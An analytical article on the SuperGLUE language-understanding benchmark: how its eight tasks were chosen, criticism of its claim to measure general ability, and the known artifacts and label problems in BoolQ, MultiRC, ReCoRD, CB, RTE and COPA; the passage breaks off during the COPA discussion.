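# The SuperGLUE benchmark: its eight tasks, its metrics and its use as a yardstick for language understanding

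## Why SuperGLUE replaced GLUE and how its tasks were chosen

SuperGLUE is a benchmark of eight English language-understanding tasks, with fixed test items and a fixed scoring rule so that anyone can compare systems. Each system's results are averaged into one score from 0 to 100. Researchers at New York University, Facebook AI Research, the University of Washington and DeepMind published it in 2019 to replace GLUE, a set of nine tasks that several of them had released the year before. The strongest baseline, or reference system, that the researchers ran scored 71.5 in 2019, compared with an estimated 89.8 for people. By October 2022 the top score was 91.3.

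Both benchmarks developed around systems built in two stages. Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large amount of unlabelled text, usually by having it predict words missing from a passage. They then fine-tune it, continuing its training on solved examples of a particular task. Each task in GLUE or SuperGLUE therefore has a training set for fine-tuning, a development set for adjusting settings, and a test set whose answers developers do not see. They upload their system's test predictions to a website, which grades them and can add the result to a public leaderboard that ranks systems by score.

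### How GLUE ran out of room

GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, came out in April 2018. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) pointed out that most language systems did one job and struggled with text unlike their training data, whereas a person who knows English can use it for anything. They gathered nine tasks, largely from existing datasets, and deliberately varied the amount of training data. They expected a system to do well on the tasks with little data only if it carried over knowledge from elsewhere.

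When GLUE launched, the best baseline averaged 70.0, and its creators concluded that solving the benchmark was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods". That judgement was soon out of date. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's first GPT model reached 72.8, and that BERT, a pretrained model Google released in October 2018, then reached 80.2.

*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) provided the first estimate of human performance on GLUE, using crowdworkers who learned each task from short instructions and 20 examples. They averaged 87.1, while the best system on 24 May 2019 scored 83.9. By early July the leading system had reached 88.4, 1.3 points above the human estimate.

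The average score does not show which tasks were still difficult. The table below lists the tasks by amount of training data, using figures from Nangia and Bowman, whose BERT run averaged 80.5. Where GLUE uses two metrics for a task, the table shows the first.

| GLUE task | What the system decides | Training examples | People | BERT | People minus BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | Whether a sentence still holds with its pronoun replaced by a given name | 634 | 95.9 | 65.1 | 30.8 |
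| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 2,500 | 93.6 | 70.1 | 23.5 |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences are paraphrases | 3,700 | 80.8 | 85.4 | −4.6 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 7,000 | 92.7 | 87.6 | 5.1 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | 66.4 | 60.5 | 5.9 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film-review sentence is positive | 67,000 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 2.9 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 108,000 | 91.2 | 92.7 | −1.5 |
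| QQP | Whether two questions on the site Quora mean the same | 364,000 | 80.4 | 89.3 | −8.9 |
| MNLI | Whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or neither | 393,000 | 92.0 | 86.7 | 5.3 |

People had a large lead on only two tasks, the two with the least training data. RTE and MNLI both test textual entailment, or whether one text implies the truth of another, and people scored about the same on both. BERT scored some 16 points lower on RTE, where it had 2,500 training examples, than on MNLI, where it had 393,000. When Nangia and Bowman cut BERT's training data to at most 500 examples per task, its GLUE average fell from 80.5 to 68.5. BERT was well ahead of people on QQP, and Nangia and Bowman suspected that this was partly because its 364,000 training examples followed a labelling convention that they could not turn into clear instructions for people.

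GLUE had little room left to measure progress, although much of language understanding remained unsolved. Wang and colleagues pointed to GLUE's diagnostic set, a small collection of sentence pairs that people trained in linguistics wrote to test things like negation and quantifiers. The best systems reached a correlation of 0.42 with the correct labels there, while human annotators reached 0.80. But the diagnostic set never counted towards the GLUE score, which was what people competed on.

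### Six criteria and about thirty proposals

The SuperGLUE team kept GLUE's leaderboard, single average score and reliance on existing datasets, but looked for harder tasks. They put out a public call to researchers in language processing and received about 30 proposals, though Bowman recalled 30 to 40 in a 2020 talk, *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*. The team judged the proposals by six criteria.

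A task had to test understanding of English. The SuperGLUE paper describes accepting any task that depended mainly on language, without a list of competences to cover, "trusting that diversity in task type, domain, etc. would naturally emerge". Critics later focused on this decision. A task also had to be too hard for the best systems of the time but manageable for ordinary people, which excluded anything that needs professional knowledge, such as reading medical notes. Finally, it needed an automatic metric that agrees with human judgement. Many tasks in which the system writes text don't meet this requirement, because the usual metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, count overlapping words and are a poor guide to quality.

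The other three criteria were practical. Training data had to be public already, and the team preferred tasks whose test answers it could keep private. Inputs and outputs had to be simple, so that nobody would win by designing a model specially for one task. QuAC, a set of question-answering dialogues, and STREUSLE, a corpus that marks up multiword expressions, did not meet this criterion. The licence had to allow research use and redistribution.

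Wang and colleagues rejected many proposed tasks because of their licence or format, or because they left too little room for improvement. For each remaining task, they ran a simple system built on BERT and collected a human baseline. They dropped the task if people did badly without long training or if BERT came too close to human performance, and they published the figures for several of the dropped tasks. F1 in the table combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

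| Rejected task | What the system decides | Metric | People | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-Wiki | Whether two sentences made of nearly the same words are paraphrases | Accuracy | 84 | 91.9 |
| Quora Insincere Questions | Whether a question is insincere | F1 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| Empathetic Reactions | How much empathy and distress a reader's reaction to a news story shows | Correlation | 0.45 and 0.35 | 0.45 and 0.55 |
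| GAP | Which of two names a pronoun refers to, if either | F1 | 94.9 | 91.0 |
| Ultra-Fine Entity Typing, yes/no version | Whether a descriptive tag fits a phrase | F1 | 60.2 | 55.0 |
| Query Well-Formedness | Whether a search query is a well-formed question | Accuracy | 88.4 | 82.3 |

GAP was a clear case for exclusion because people did very well and BERT did nearly as well, which left little to measure. The case against PAWS is less clear. Its designers scrambled word order to catch systems that only match words, which seems like the kind of task SuperGLUE was meant to include. It was excluded because crowdworkers scored only 84, but the SuperGLUE paper warns that its human scores depend on how clear the instructions were and how engaged the workers were. With better-trained annotators, PAWS might have been kept. A rule that compares a machine with hastily trained people excludes some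 tasks because the machine is good at them and others because the instructions were hard to write, and the two scores alone don't always show which reason applies.

"SuperGLUE: A Stickier Benchmark for General-Purpose Language Understanding Systems" does not state how large a gap between human and model scores a task needed. It calls the 6.1-point gap on Query Well-Formedness too small, and the narrowest gap it reports among the tasks in its first version is 9.6 points, on WiC, so the cutoff was between the two. The cutoff was rough anyway, since a point of accuracy and a point of F1 are different quantities, and people scored only 80 on WiC.

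### Seven tasks, six tasks, eight tasks

The team posted a trial version in May 2019 and warned that small changes might follow before they froze the benchmark in early July. In that version they announce seven tasks. Their tables list six:

- RTE, which came over from GLUE unchanged;
- WSC, in which a system decides whether a pronoun refers to a given noun phrase, and which is GLUE's WNLI in a new format;
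- CB, another entailment task;
- COPA, on causes and effects;
- MultiRC, on questions about a paragraph;
- WiC, on whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

The paper's summary of what is new also adds up to six tasks, two old and four new. The seventh was probably GAP. The caption to the results describes how GAP is reported, with an F1 score and a bias score, but the results have no column for it and the appendix lists it among the rejected tasks. Most likely, GAP was dropped very late and nobody corrected the count.

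The version that reviewers saw for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, also had six tasks. The first reviewer on the conference's review page, *SuperGLUE* (2019), counts the small number as an advantage because researchers might then analyse each dataset in depth rather than just report the average.

The final benchmark has eight tasks, up from six. The additions are BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions about a passage, and ReCoRD, in which a system fills in a name missing from a statement about a news article. Overall scores hardly changed, with the best baseline going from 69.7 to 71.5 and the human estimate from 89.6 to 89.8. But the additions raised the number of tasks that ask questions about a passage from one to three, and they have the largest training sets in the benchmark. This fits a little awkwardly with the SuperGLUE team's reply to reviewers,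 in which they said they had hesitated to add tasks similar to existing ones and gave question answering as the obvious example. It also weakens the emphasis on small datasets that they defended in the same reply.

### What follows from selecting against BERT

Every task in SuperGLUE is there partly because one model, BERT, did poorly on it in the spring of 2019. Bowman and Dahl (2021) put this more strongly than the original paper in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They report that the team had to exclude the large majority of submitted tasks because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers. Samuel Bowman was an author of both GLUE and SuperGLUE. If their account is right, the 18-point gap between the best baseline and people at launch is a poor measure of how far machines trailed people in English generally, because the team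 chose tasks that had a gap. The average gap across all the submitted tasks would have been much smaller. The team partly acknowledges this by remarking that the gap "is not *massive*" even though they had kept only the hardest submissions.

A task can also be hard for BERT for reasons that have little to do with understanding. The SuperGLUE paper suggests that BERT may do well on sentence pairs because its pretraining used that format, in which case a filter built on BERT would favour tasks in other formats. Scarce data is another reason, as the comparison of RTE with MNLI suggests. A variant of BERT trained on several GLUE tasks together raised the RTE score from 70.1 to 85.1 with no new RTE examples. The SuperGLUE paper reports a similar but smaller experiment, in which extra training on MNLI raised BERT's RTE score from 70.1 to 77.7. Much of the early room for improvement on SuperGLUE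 was therefore room to make better use of related data. That ability is worth measuring, and the paper deliberately gives more weight to tasks with few examples, but it is narrower than the benchmark's name suggests.

The filter also removed whole areas of language. GLUE contained two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP, and BERT beat people on both. PAWS, a paraphrase task proposed for SuperGLUE, was also rejected. SuperGLUE has no tasks on paraphrase, sentiment or grammaticality, so a system could get worse at recognising paraphrases without lowering its score. Bowman and Dahl describe the same danger in adversarial filtering, which builds a dataset from the individual examples that a reference model gets wrong. They argue that this method can remove skills that the task needs and the reference model already has, and that it rewards new models for making different mistakes from the reference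 model, whether or not they make fewer. The SuperGLUE team filtered whole tasks rather than individual examples, so the second problem is much weaker here, but the loss of coverage applies directly.

The ranking of systems on SuperGLUE can depend on the choice of tasks. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, used the task-by-task results of 55 models to recompute the SuperGLUE average for every possible subset of the eight tasks. Across the 70 subsets of four tasks, six different models ranked first, and the lists of the top three or top five models differed in almost 60 cases. The models were mostly variations on one architecture from a single study, and similar models would be expected to change places easily, so the result probably exaggerates the problem for systems that are far apart. It is still a serious warning about close contests near the top of a leaderboard,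 and it suggests that a different set of task proposals in early 2019 could have produced a different winner.

### The dispute over "general-purpose"

The full title of the SuperGLUE paper describes a benchmark for "general-purpose language understanding systems". To learn the basis for this description, the third NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the authors could sort the tasks by the aspect of language understanding each one reveals, and whether there was "a deeper motivation" for the selection than difficulty. The reviewer also asked whether overlap between the tasks would bias the overall score.

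SuperGLUE's developers replied that they had deliberately not started from a set of skills. They said that the field has no standard list of such skills and that most tasks require several at once, so a good score would not show which ones a system had. They had instead aimed for the greatest difficulty and diversity among existing, vetted datasets. They did identify what most of the tasks test, such as causal reasoning in COPA and combining facts from several sentences in MultiRC, and described RTE as a mixture of many abilities. They defended overlap between tasks as useful because a system should show the same ability in different settings. The reviewer accepted these arguments and raised the paper's score to 8.

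Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) raised the objection again, more harshly, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They compare benchmarks of general ability to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that claims to hold everything in the world but turns out to consist of arbitrary rooms. They argue that a real test of progress towards general cognitive abilities would have tasks chosen systematically or from a theory of those abilities. They call GLUE's tasks "samples of convenience", which people in the field found interesting at the time and which were then filtered by licence, format and how much room they left for models to improve. The passage is about GLUE, but the thirty proposals and the practical filters it describes are SuperGLUE's, so the criticism properly applies to SuperGLUE.

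They also say that GLUE's tasks leave out the proper handling of negation. None of the scored tasks deliberately targets it, though GLUE's diagnostic set does label examples of negation and double negation. Their objection that the benchmarks mix knowledge of English with knowledge of the world is stronger. The rules of English are limited and carry over from one text to another, while world knowledge has no limit, and a reader cannot tell from one average which of the two a system lacks. As an example of the claims this vocabulary leads to, they cite Microsoft's announcement in January 2021 that its model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, which Microsoft called "an important milestone toward general AI".

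Raji and colleagues grant that such a benchmark could test a specific and perhaps well-defined kind of generality, namely whether linguistic knowledge gained on one task helps with others. GLUE was designed with that aim in 2018, but SuperGLUE's rules do not require it. A team may submit a separate system for each task, and the SuperGLUE paper's own baselines are copies of BERT fine-tuned separately. The benchmark can therefore show that one method, pretraining plus fine-tuning, works on eight quite different datasets, which is a real finding about the method. The reply to the reviewer gives a good reason for not starting from a theory of language understanding, but the same reason makes it hard to say what an average score of 85 measures.

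Recent work suggests that SuperGLUE was fairly typical in this. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers check 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability that the test names. Of the articles, 78.2% defined the ability they measured, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Some 38.2% reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid. By the standards these reviewers recommend, SuperGLUE does poorly on definition and on its use of ready-made datasets. It did better than most by having a human baseline from the start, since only 32.4% of the articles compared models with one.

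High scores on such benchmarks may not carry over to other tests of the same ability. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with strong results on established reasoning and language-understanding benchmarks had difficulty with puzzles in small invented languages. The paper rejects the explanation that the puzzles simply test something else, because it treats abstraction over meaning as a necessary part of what people call reasoning. It argues instead that at least some of the benchmarks are at fault, since many were never shown to require the ability they are meant to test. This argument depends on accepting the paper's view of what reasoning includes.

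Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from a large collection of scores and infers the abilities that might explain them, without fixing a list of skills beforehand. The thesis uses a latent factor model, the kind of method psychologists use to infer traits from questionnaires. When applied to language models, the ordinary version produced one dominant factor that seemed to reflect little more than model size. A version that accounts for size separately gave more interpretable abilities and better predictions on tasks left out of the fit. The data came from BIG-Bench Hard, a later and larger set of tasks, so the finding applies to SuperGLUE only by analogy. If it does apply, a rising average over SuperGLUE's eight varied tasks partly reflects models getting bigger.

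## The three tasks that ask questions about a passage: BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD

BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD contain more than 90% of SuperGLUE's training examples, and ReCoRD alone contains about 80%.

The table gives the sizes of the three tasks and two sets of test scores that Wang and colleagues reported in 2019. One set is from a fixed rule that ignores the question, and the other is from fine-tuned BERT. For tasks with two metrics, the table lists F1 first and then exact match, which is stricter. Passage lengths are in tokens (words and punctuation marks).

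| Task | What the system returns | Training / development / test questions | Average passage length | Fixed rule | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes or no | 9,427 / 3,270 / 3,245 | 108 | 62.3 | 77.4 |
| MultiRC | True or false for each listed answer | 5,100 / 953 / 1,800 | 263 | 61.1 / 0.3 | 70.0 / 24.0 |
| ReCoRD | A name from the passage | 100,730 / 10,000 / 10,000 | 169 | 33.4 / 32.5 | 72.0 / 71.3 |

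### BoolQ: yes/no questions from Google searches

Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) built *BoolQ* from anonymised search queries, so its questions come from people who wanted to know the answer. In many other reading datasets, paid workers write questions about a text in front of them, and those questions often need little more than matching words. The team kept queries that were long enough, began with one of 13 words such as "is", "did" or "can", and brought up a Wikipedia page among the first five results. An annotator then judged whether each question was clear and factual, looked through the page for a passage that answered it, and marked the answer as yes or no. This produced about 13,000 questions. Another 3,000, all used for training, came from Natural Questions, an earlier Google dataset built in much the same way.

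The SuperGLUE paper's example from BoolQ pairs a short passage about Barq's, an American root beer, with the question "is barq's root beer a pepsi product". The correct answer is no. In the passage, the Barq family owns the brand and the Coca-Cola Company bottles it. Pepsi isn't mentioned, so the system has to connect Coca-Cola with the fact that Pepsi is its rival. About 62% of the answers in the dataset are yes, so a system that always answered yes would be right more often than not.

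Like the root beer question, most BoolQ questions require inference. Clark and colleagues sorted a sample by the reasoning each question required and found that only 38.7% could be answered from a restatement of the question in the passage. For the rest, a reader had to generalise from an example, use outside knowledge, or notice that the passage would have mentioned something had it been true. Clark and colleagues suggest two reasons. People usually ask for a simple fact directly ("When was Obama born?") and save yes/no questions for more complicated matters. Negation is also rare in both the questions and the passages, so a "no" usually depends on seeing that one positive statement rules out another.

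Their training experiments support the second reason. Extra training on MultiNLI, the entailment data behind GLUE's MNLI task, raised BERT's test accuracy on BoolQ from 76.7 to 80.4. Without MultiNLI's contradiction examples, almost all the gain on the development set disappeared. Question-answering datasets were less useful. The best one took a smaller model, with no language-model pretraining, from 69.6 to 72.8, while MultiNLI took it to 75.6. So although BoolQ looks like a question-answering task, it has a lot in common with textual entailment, which SuperGLUE already tests in RTE and CB.

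### How far to trust a BoolQ score

A model can sometimes answer a dataset's questions correctly from patterns in the data, without understanding the text. To check BoolQ for this, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the questions alone and then on the passages alone. Its accuracy on the development set was 64.5% and 66.7% respectively, compared with 62.2% for always answering "yes". Given both question and passage, it averaged 76.9%. The passages alone hint at the answer, possibly because plain factual introductions tend to go with "yes", but this adds only a few points.

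The labels are a bigger concern, because each one depends on a single annotator. Three of the authors relabelled 110 random examples, discussing any disagreements, and the original labels matched theirs 90% of the time. They considered six of the mismatches debatable and five plain errors. If the test set has a similar share of errors, a system that answered every question correctly would lose four or five points to them, and perhaps more on the debatable cases. A sample of 110 is too small to give a precise error rate, but the errors in it make small differences between systems that score around 90 hard to interpret.

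Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, looked for a different weakness. Because test questions come from the same process as training questions, a system can do well by relying on patterns that hold only for questions of that kind. For ten datasets, including BoolQ, researchers who knew the material made small edits to existing test items, usually ones that changed the correct answer. For example, one BoolQ question is whether the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup, and according to its passage they reached the finals once and lost. Changing "losing to" to "beating" in that passage would turn the answer from no to yes with almost no other change to the wording. The editors worked without seeing a model's answers, so that the edits would not target one model's particular mistakes.

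The edited BoolQ set has 339 items made from 70 originals. RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, scored 86.1% on the original test and 71.1% on the edited items. For 59.0% of the 70 originals, it answered the original and all its edited versions correctly. If its errors had fallen at random and each original had the same number of edited versions, that figure would have been about one in six, so RoBERTa seems to have handled some passages reliably and failed repeatedly on others.

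Some of the 15-point drop may be because the edited questions are harder. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets and scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items, but BoolQ was not one of them. It also had the fewest contrast sets in the study. Still, the drop is more than twice the largest loss among the human testers, which suggests that RoBERTa's 86.1 overstated its reading comprehension. Contrast sets can expose this kind of failure but can't rule it out, since nobody can write every possible edit. The result is also from 2020 and doesn't show how current models would do.

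### MultiRC: several answers, each true or false

Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Beyond the Surface*, wanted questions that no single sentence could answer. The team, from the University of Pennsylvania, the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Saarland University, took 871 paragraphs from seven kinds of text, including news, fiction, school science books and reports on the September 11 attacks. Crowdworkers then built the dataset in four steps:

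1. Five workers per paragraph each wrote three to five questions, with a correct answer and the numbers of the sentences needed to reach it.
2. Other workers saw a question beside just one of those sentences and judged whether that sentence was enough. A question passed only if, for every sentence, the majority judged that it was not.
3. Three workers per question wrote as many correct and incorrect answers as they could think of.
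4. Three more workers answered the finished questions and flagged errors, which the researchers reviewed by hand.

In the SuperGLUE paper's MultiRC example, Susan invites five friends to her birthday party. One can't come because she is sick, but on the day all five turn up. The question is "Did Susan's sick friend recover?" Three of the five options are true: "Yes, she recovered", "Yes" and "Yes, she was at Susan's party". The other two, "No" and "No, she didn't recover", are false. To answer correctly, a system has to connect the sentence about the sick friend with the later one about everyone arriving.

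The system judges each option separately and isn't told how many are true. Questions have an average of 5.44 options, of which 2.58 are correct, so the system can't rely on elimination to find the correct ones. It could even mark both "Yes" and "No" as true for Susan's friend. A more ordinary mistake would be to accept the two shorter true options and reject "Yes, she was at Susan's party". Four of the five judgements would be right, but exact match would count the whole question as wrong. This helps explain why BERT scored 70.0 on F1 but only 24.0 on exact match.

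False options in MultiRC often repeat wording from the paragraph. One of Khashabi and colleagues' examples asks what human children learn from playing games and sports, and one option is "hunting skills", which the paragraph describes as something big cats practise. Across the dataset, 35.0% of correct options and 25.8% of incorrect ones appear word for word in their paragraph, so copied wording is only a weak sign that an option is correct.

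BERT's F1 of 70.0 is less impressive given that the fixed rule scores 61.1. A system that marked everything false would score zero on F1, so the 61.1 must come from marking everything true. The same rule gets 0.3 on exact match, because hardly any question has only true options. The options within a question also overlap. All three true answers about Susan's friend express one fact, so a system that recognizes that fact gets credit three times, and the test checks fewer separate things than it has options.

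### What the MultiRC counts mean

Wang and colleagues list 5,100 training, 953 development and 1,800 test items for MultiRC, and in the table's caption they describe these as answers to 456, 83 and 166 questions. The files they distribute contradict this, as they contain 27,243, 4,848 and 9,693 answer options. If 5,100, 953 and 1,800 are the numbers of questions, each question has a little over five options, close to the average in the original MultiRC paper. The figures 456, 83 and 166 must then be the numbers of paragraphs, with about eleven questions each, which is also about the ratio in the original dataset.

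The correction matters for judging the test's reliability, because 1,800 questions support much finer comparisons than 166 would. But the questions come from only 166 paragraphs, and a system that misunderstands one paragraph may get several questions wrong. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *MultiRC* page, the dataset's makers held back about 40% of the questions for evaluation and planned to release them in stages, so that developers would not gradually tune their systems to one test set. SuperGLUE uses the first two of those releases.

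Wang and colleagues chose MultiRC partly because its questions require facts from several sentences, but more than a quarter of the questions SuperGLUE uses may be answerable from one sentence. Khashabi and colleagues count 9,872 questions in the full dataset, of which only 5,825 are multi-sentence questions that passed the second step above. SuperGLUE uses 7,853 questions, so at least 2,028 of them must fall outside that group.

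The MultiRC training file from the University of Pennsylvania tags each question "true" or "false", which almost certainly records whether it passed Khashabi and colleagues' check that answering it takes more than one sentence. In the first eight paragraphs, 68 of 106 questions are tagged "true". One of the others asks which neighbours of Malaysia had recently suffered natural disasters, and a single sentence of the article names Indonesia and the Philippines. Khashabi and colleagues had found the same fault in an older dataset, MCTest, where about half of a sample of supposedly multi-sentence questions needed only one sentence. Although their check was meant to prevent this, SuperGLUE includes questions that failed it. Some of those may still be hard, but a MultiRC score only partly measures the ability to combine sentences.

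### ReCoRD: a name missing from the news

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), from Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft Research, built a much larger dataset, *ReCoRD*, by generating the questions automatically. They collected 170,000 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Each passage consisted of the article's opening paragraphs, which usually summarise a news story, and the bullet-point highlights that both outlets add. Software then picked sentences from later in the article and replaced one name in each with a blank. To discourage simple matching, it skipped any sentence that shared three consecutive words with the passage. Every name in the sentence also had to appear in the passage.

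SuperGLUE's example passage for ReCoRD is a CNN report that Puerto Rico had voted for statehood, a change that only Congress can approve. The system receives the report, its highlight, and a list of the names they contain, including "Puerto Rico", "US", "State Electoral Commission" and "Ricardo Rossello", the governor. It is also given another sentence from the article with one name removed, and must choose the missing name from the list.

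In an example from Zhang and colleagues' paper, the passage describes a lawsuit claiming that Led Zeppelin took "Stairway to Heaven" from "Taurus", a song by the band Spirit. In the sentence to complete, parts of "Stairway to Heaven" sound almost identical to parts of something else, and the answer is "Taurus". A system might plausibly choose the band, "Spirit", and would score nothing. If an article refers to the same person in several ways, any of them is correct, so both "Diego Forlan" and "Forlan" count in a story about the footballer. Software found these alternatives by tracing which names refer to the same thing, so the list may occasionally miss a correct form.

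The automatic process produced about 770,000 questions. Zhang and colleagues tested SAN, a strong reading system of the time, on them and discarded the 68% that it answered correctly. For the training set, they kept only the remaining questions that one crowdworker got right. For the development and test sets, two workers had to do so. Workers answered only about half of the questions correctly. The human score of about 91 on ReCoRD was measured on questions that two people had already answered correctly.

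The SAN step is the example-by-example filtering that Bowman and Dahl warned about. Zhang and colleagues checked whether it had made the dataset especially hard for SAN. On the finished test set, SAN scored 40.7 on F1, against 39.8 for DocQA and 37.8 for QANet, two other leading systems, so the filter had clearly not singled SAN out. But because SAN shares many components with its competitors, the comparison can't show how hard the dataset would be for a different kind of system.

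Zhang and colleagues sorted 100 ReCoRD development questions by hand and concluded that 75 required common sense, meaning everyday knowledge that the passage does not spell out. Three required only recognizing a paraphrase, and six were ambiguous. In one of the ambiguous questions, an executive at the Australian company Wesfarmers suggests that its rival Aldi may not pay its fair share of tax, and the system must say which company's tax rate averaged almost 31%. The official answer is Aldi, though the passage does not give enough information to tell.

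A system can also get many ReCoRD questions right without reading the sentence it has to complete. Wang and colleagues' fixed rule chooses the name that overlaps most with the other names on the list, which tends to be whoever the story is mainly about. It found the correct answer 32.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for random guessing. ASReader, a system designed for fill-in-the-blank questions, scored 29.8% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Because this shortcut exists, a correct answer is weaker evidence that a system used common sense, even though a careful reader may well need it to answer the question.

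Each name missing from a ReCoRD question appears in its original place in the published news article. Zhang and colleagues worried that developers could download the articles with a public script and look up the answers, so they gathered 22,000 additional articles for the development and test sets. About 70% of the material in those sets comes from the additional articles and the rest from the public collection. All of it had appeared on the two news sites, though, so a language model pretrained on a large crawl of the web may have seen the complete sentence before the test. BoolQ and MultiRC are less exposed to this problem because people wrote their answers separately from the source texts.

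## The five tasks on short texts: CB, RTE, COPA, WiC and WSC

The inputs to the other five tasks range from a single sentence to a short dialogue. They have few training examples but supply five of the eight scores in SuperGLUE's average, so a flaw in a few hundred items can greatly affect that average.

The accuracy figures in the table come from the trial version that Wang and colleagues posted in May 2019. One column is for a system that always gives the same answer, and the other is for fine-tuned BERT.

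| Task | What the system decides | Training / development / test items | Same answer every time | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | Whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it, or neither | 250 / 56 / 250 | 48.4 | 84.4 |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 2,500 / 277 / 3,000 | 50.4 | 70.1 |
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect | 400 / 100 / 500 | 50.0 | 69.0 |
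| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two contexts | 5,428 / 638 / 1,400 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| WSC | Whether a pronoun refers to a marked noun phrase | 554 / 104 / 146 | 65.1 | 68.5 |

Four of these sizes differ from the ones in the SuperGLUE paper. The most important difference is in RTE's test set, which the paper lists as 300 items, probably because somebody left out a zero. In the GLUE paper, Wang and colleagues give it as 3,000, and SuperGLUE uses the same RTE data. The scores also support the larger number. A system that always gave the same answer scored 50.4 on RTE, which is impossible with 300 items, since 151 correct answers would score 50.3 and 152 would score 50.7.

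The same check on the published development scores gives 56 items for CB and 277 for RTE, while the paper lists 57 and 278. The paper also rounds WiC's training set up to 6,000 pairs. The correction to RTE's test set, from 300 items to 3,000, makes its scores more reliable for comparing systems. At 90% accuracy, the random choice of test items would typically move a score by about half a point on 3,000 items, but by 1.7 points on 300.

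### CB and RTE: does the text support the statement?

Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Mandy Simons and Judith Tonhauser published the CommitmentBank, or CB, in 2019. Its passages come from the *Wall Street Journal*, British fiction and transcribed conversations, and each contains a clause embedded in a larger sentence. Annotators rated how committed the writer or speaker was to the truth of that clause.

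The instructions that Wang and colleagues wrote for crowdworkers show why it can be hard to judge what a speaker believes. Someone who says "I didn't know she had a sense of humor" believes that she has one, but someone who says that Olivia "didn't manage to pass the test" is certain that she failed. Both sentences contain "didn't", and the difference comes from the verbs "know" and "manage".

SuperGLUE turns CB into an entailment task with the same three classes as GLUE's MNLI. The system receives the passage and, as a separate statement, the embedded clause. In the SuperGLUE paper's example, a speaker hopes that employers will help with child care and asks the other person whether they are setting a trend. The statement is "they are setting a trend", and the correct answer is "unknown" because the speaker only asked whether this was true.

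Wang and colleagues kept only the passages on which annotator agreement was above 80%, or 85% in the trial version. They describe the low-agreement passages as more ambiguous and generally harder to classify. The filter makes CB's labels more reliable but removes unclear cases, so a high score is weak evidence that a system can interpret a speaker who is only partly committed to a claim. Few of the remaining passages are neutral, so CB uses macro F1 as well as accuracy.

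CB's development set is too small to be much use for tuning. Each answer changes accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, and BERT's accuracy was 94.6% on this set but 84.4% on the trial version's test set. A developer who used the development set to choose between two versions of a system could easily pick the worse one.

RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) has two labels, "entailment" and "not entailment". The data comes from a series of annual competitions, the first of which Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised. The GLUE team merged the first, second, third and fifth. It left out the fourth because the data is not public, and the sixth and seventh because they used a different kind of task. Where a competition had three labels, the team combined "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailment". Unlike CB, RTE therefore doesn't test whether a system can tell a statement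 that the text contradicts from one that it leaves open.

The SuperGLUE paper's RTE example is a news sentence reporting that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer. The second text is "Christopher Reeve had an accident", which the first text does not imply. Reeve did have a famous accident, a fall from a horse in 1995, but a system must judge only what the sentence supports. In BoolQ and ReCoRD, by contrast, outside knowledge often helps. This is a small example of the mixture of language and world knowledge that Raji and colleagues objected to.

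### COPA and its telltale words

In COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, the system reads a sentence and picks the more likely of two causes or two effects. Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Adrian Bejan and Andrew Gordon published its 1,000 handcrafted questions in 2011, drawing topics from blogs and a photography encyclopedia. SuperGLUE keeps their 500 test questions and divides the other 500 into training and development sets.

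In the SuperGLUE paper's COPA example, the premise is "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and the task is to choose its cause. The options are "The sun was rising", which is correct, and "The grass was cut". The wording doesn't give the answer, so a reader has to know how shadows form.

Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, checked whether a system could answer COPA questions correctly without knowledge of cause and effect. They first counted words in the 500 questions that SuperGLUE uses for training and development. In 17% of them, "the" appeared in only one of the two answers, and that answer was correct 38.8% of the time. When only one answer contained "was", it was correct 61.8% of the time. A system could learn these habits of the question writers during fine-tuning.

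They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the answers alone, without the opening sentence. This should have left it guessing, but it scored 59.6%. They classed the 190 test questions that this answers-only system got right in all three training runs as easy, and the other 310 as hard. With the full questions, BERT scored 83.9% on the easy ones and 71.9% on the hard ones, while RoBERTa scored 91.6% and 85.3%. An older method, which counted how often words occur together in a large collection of text, scored about 65% on both. It had not used COPA's training questions, so it could not have learned patterns from them.

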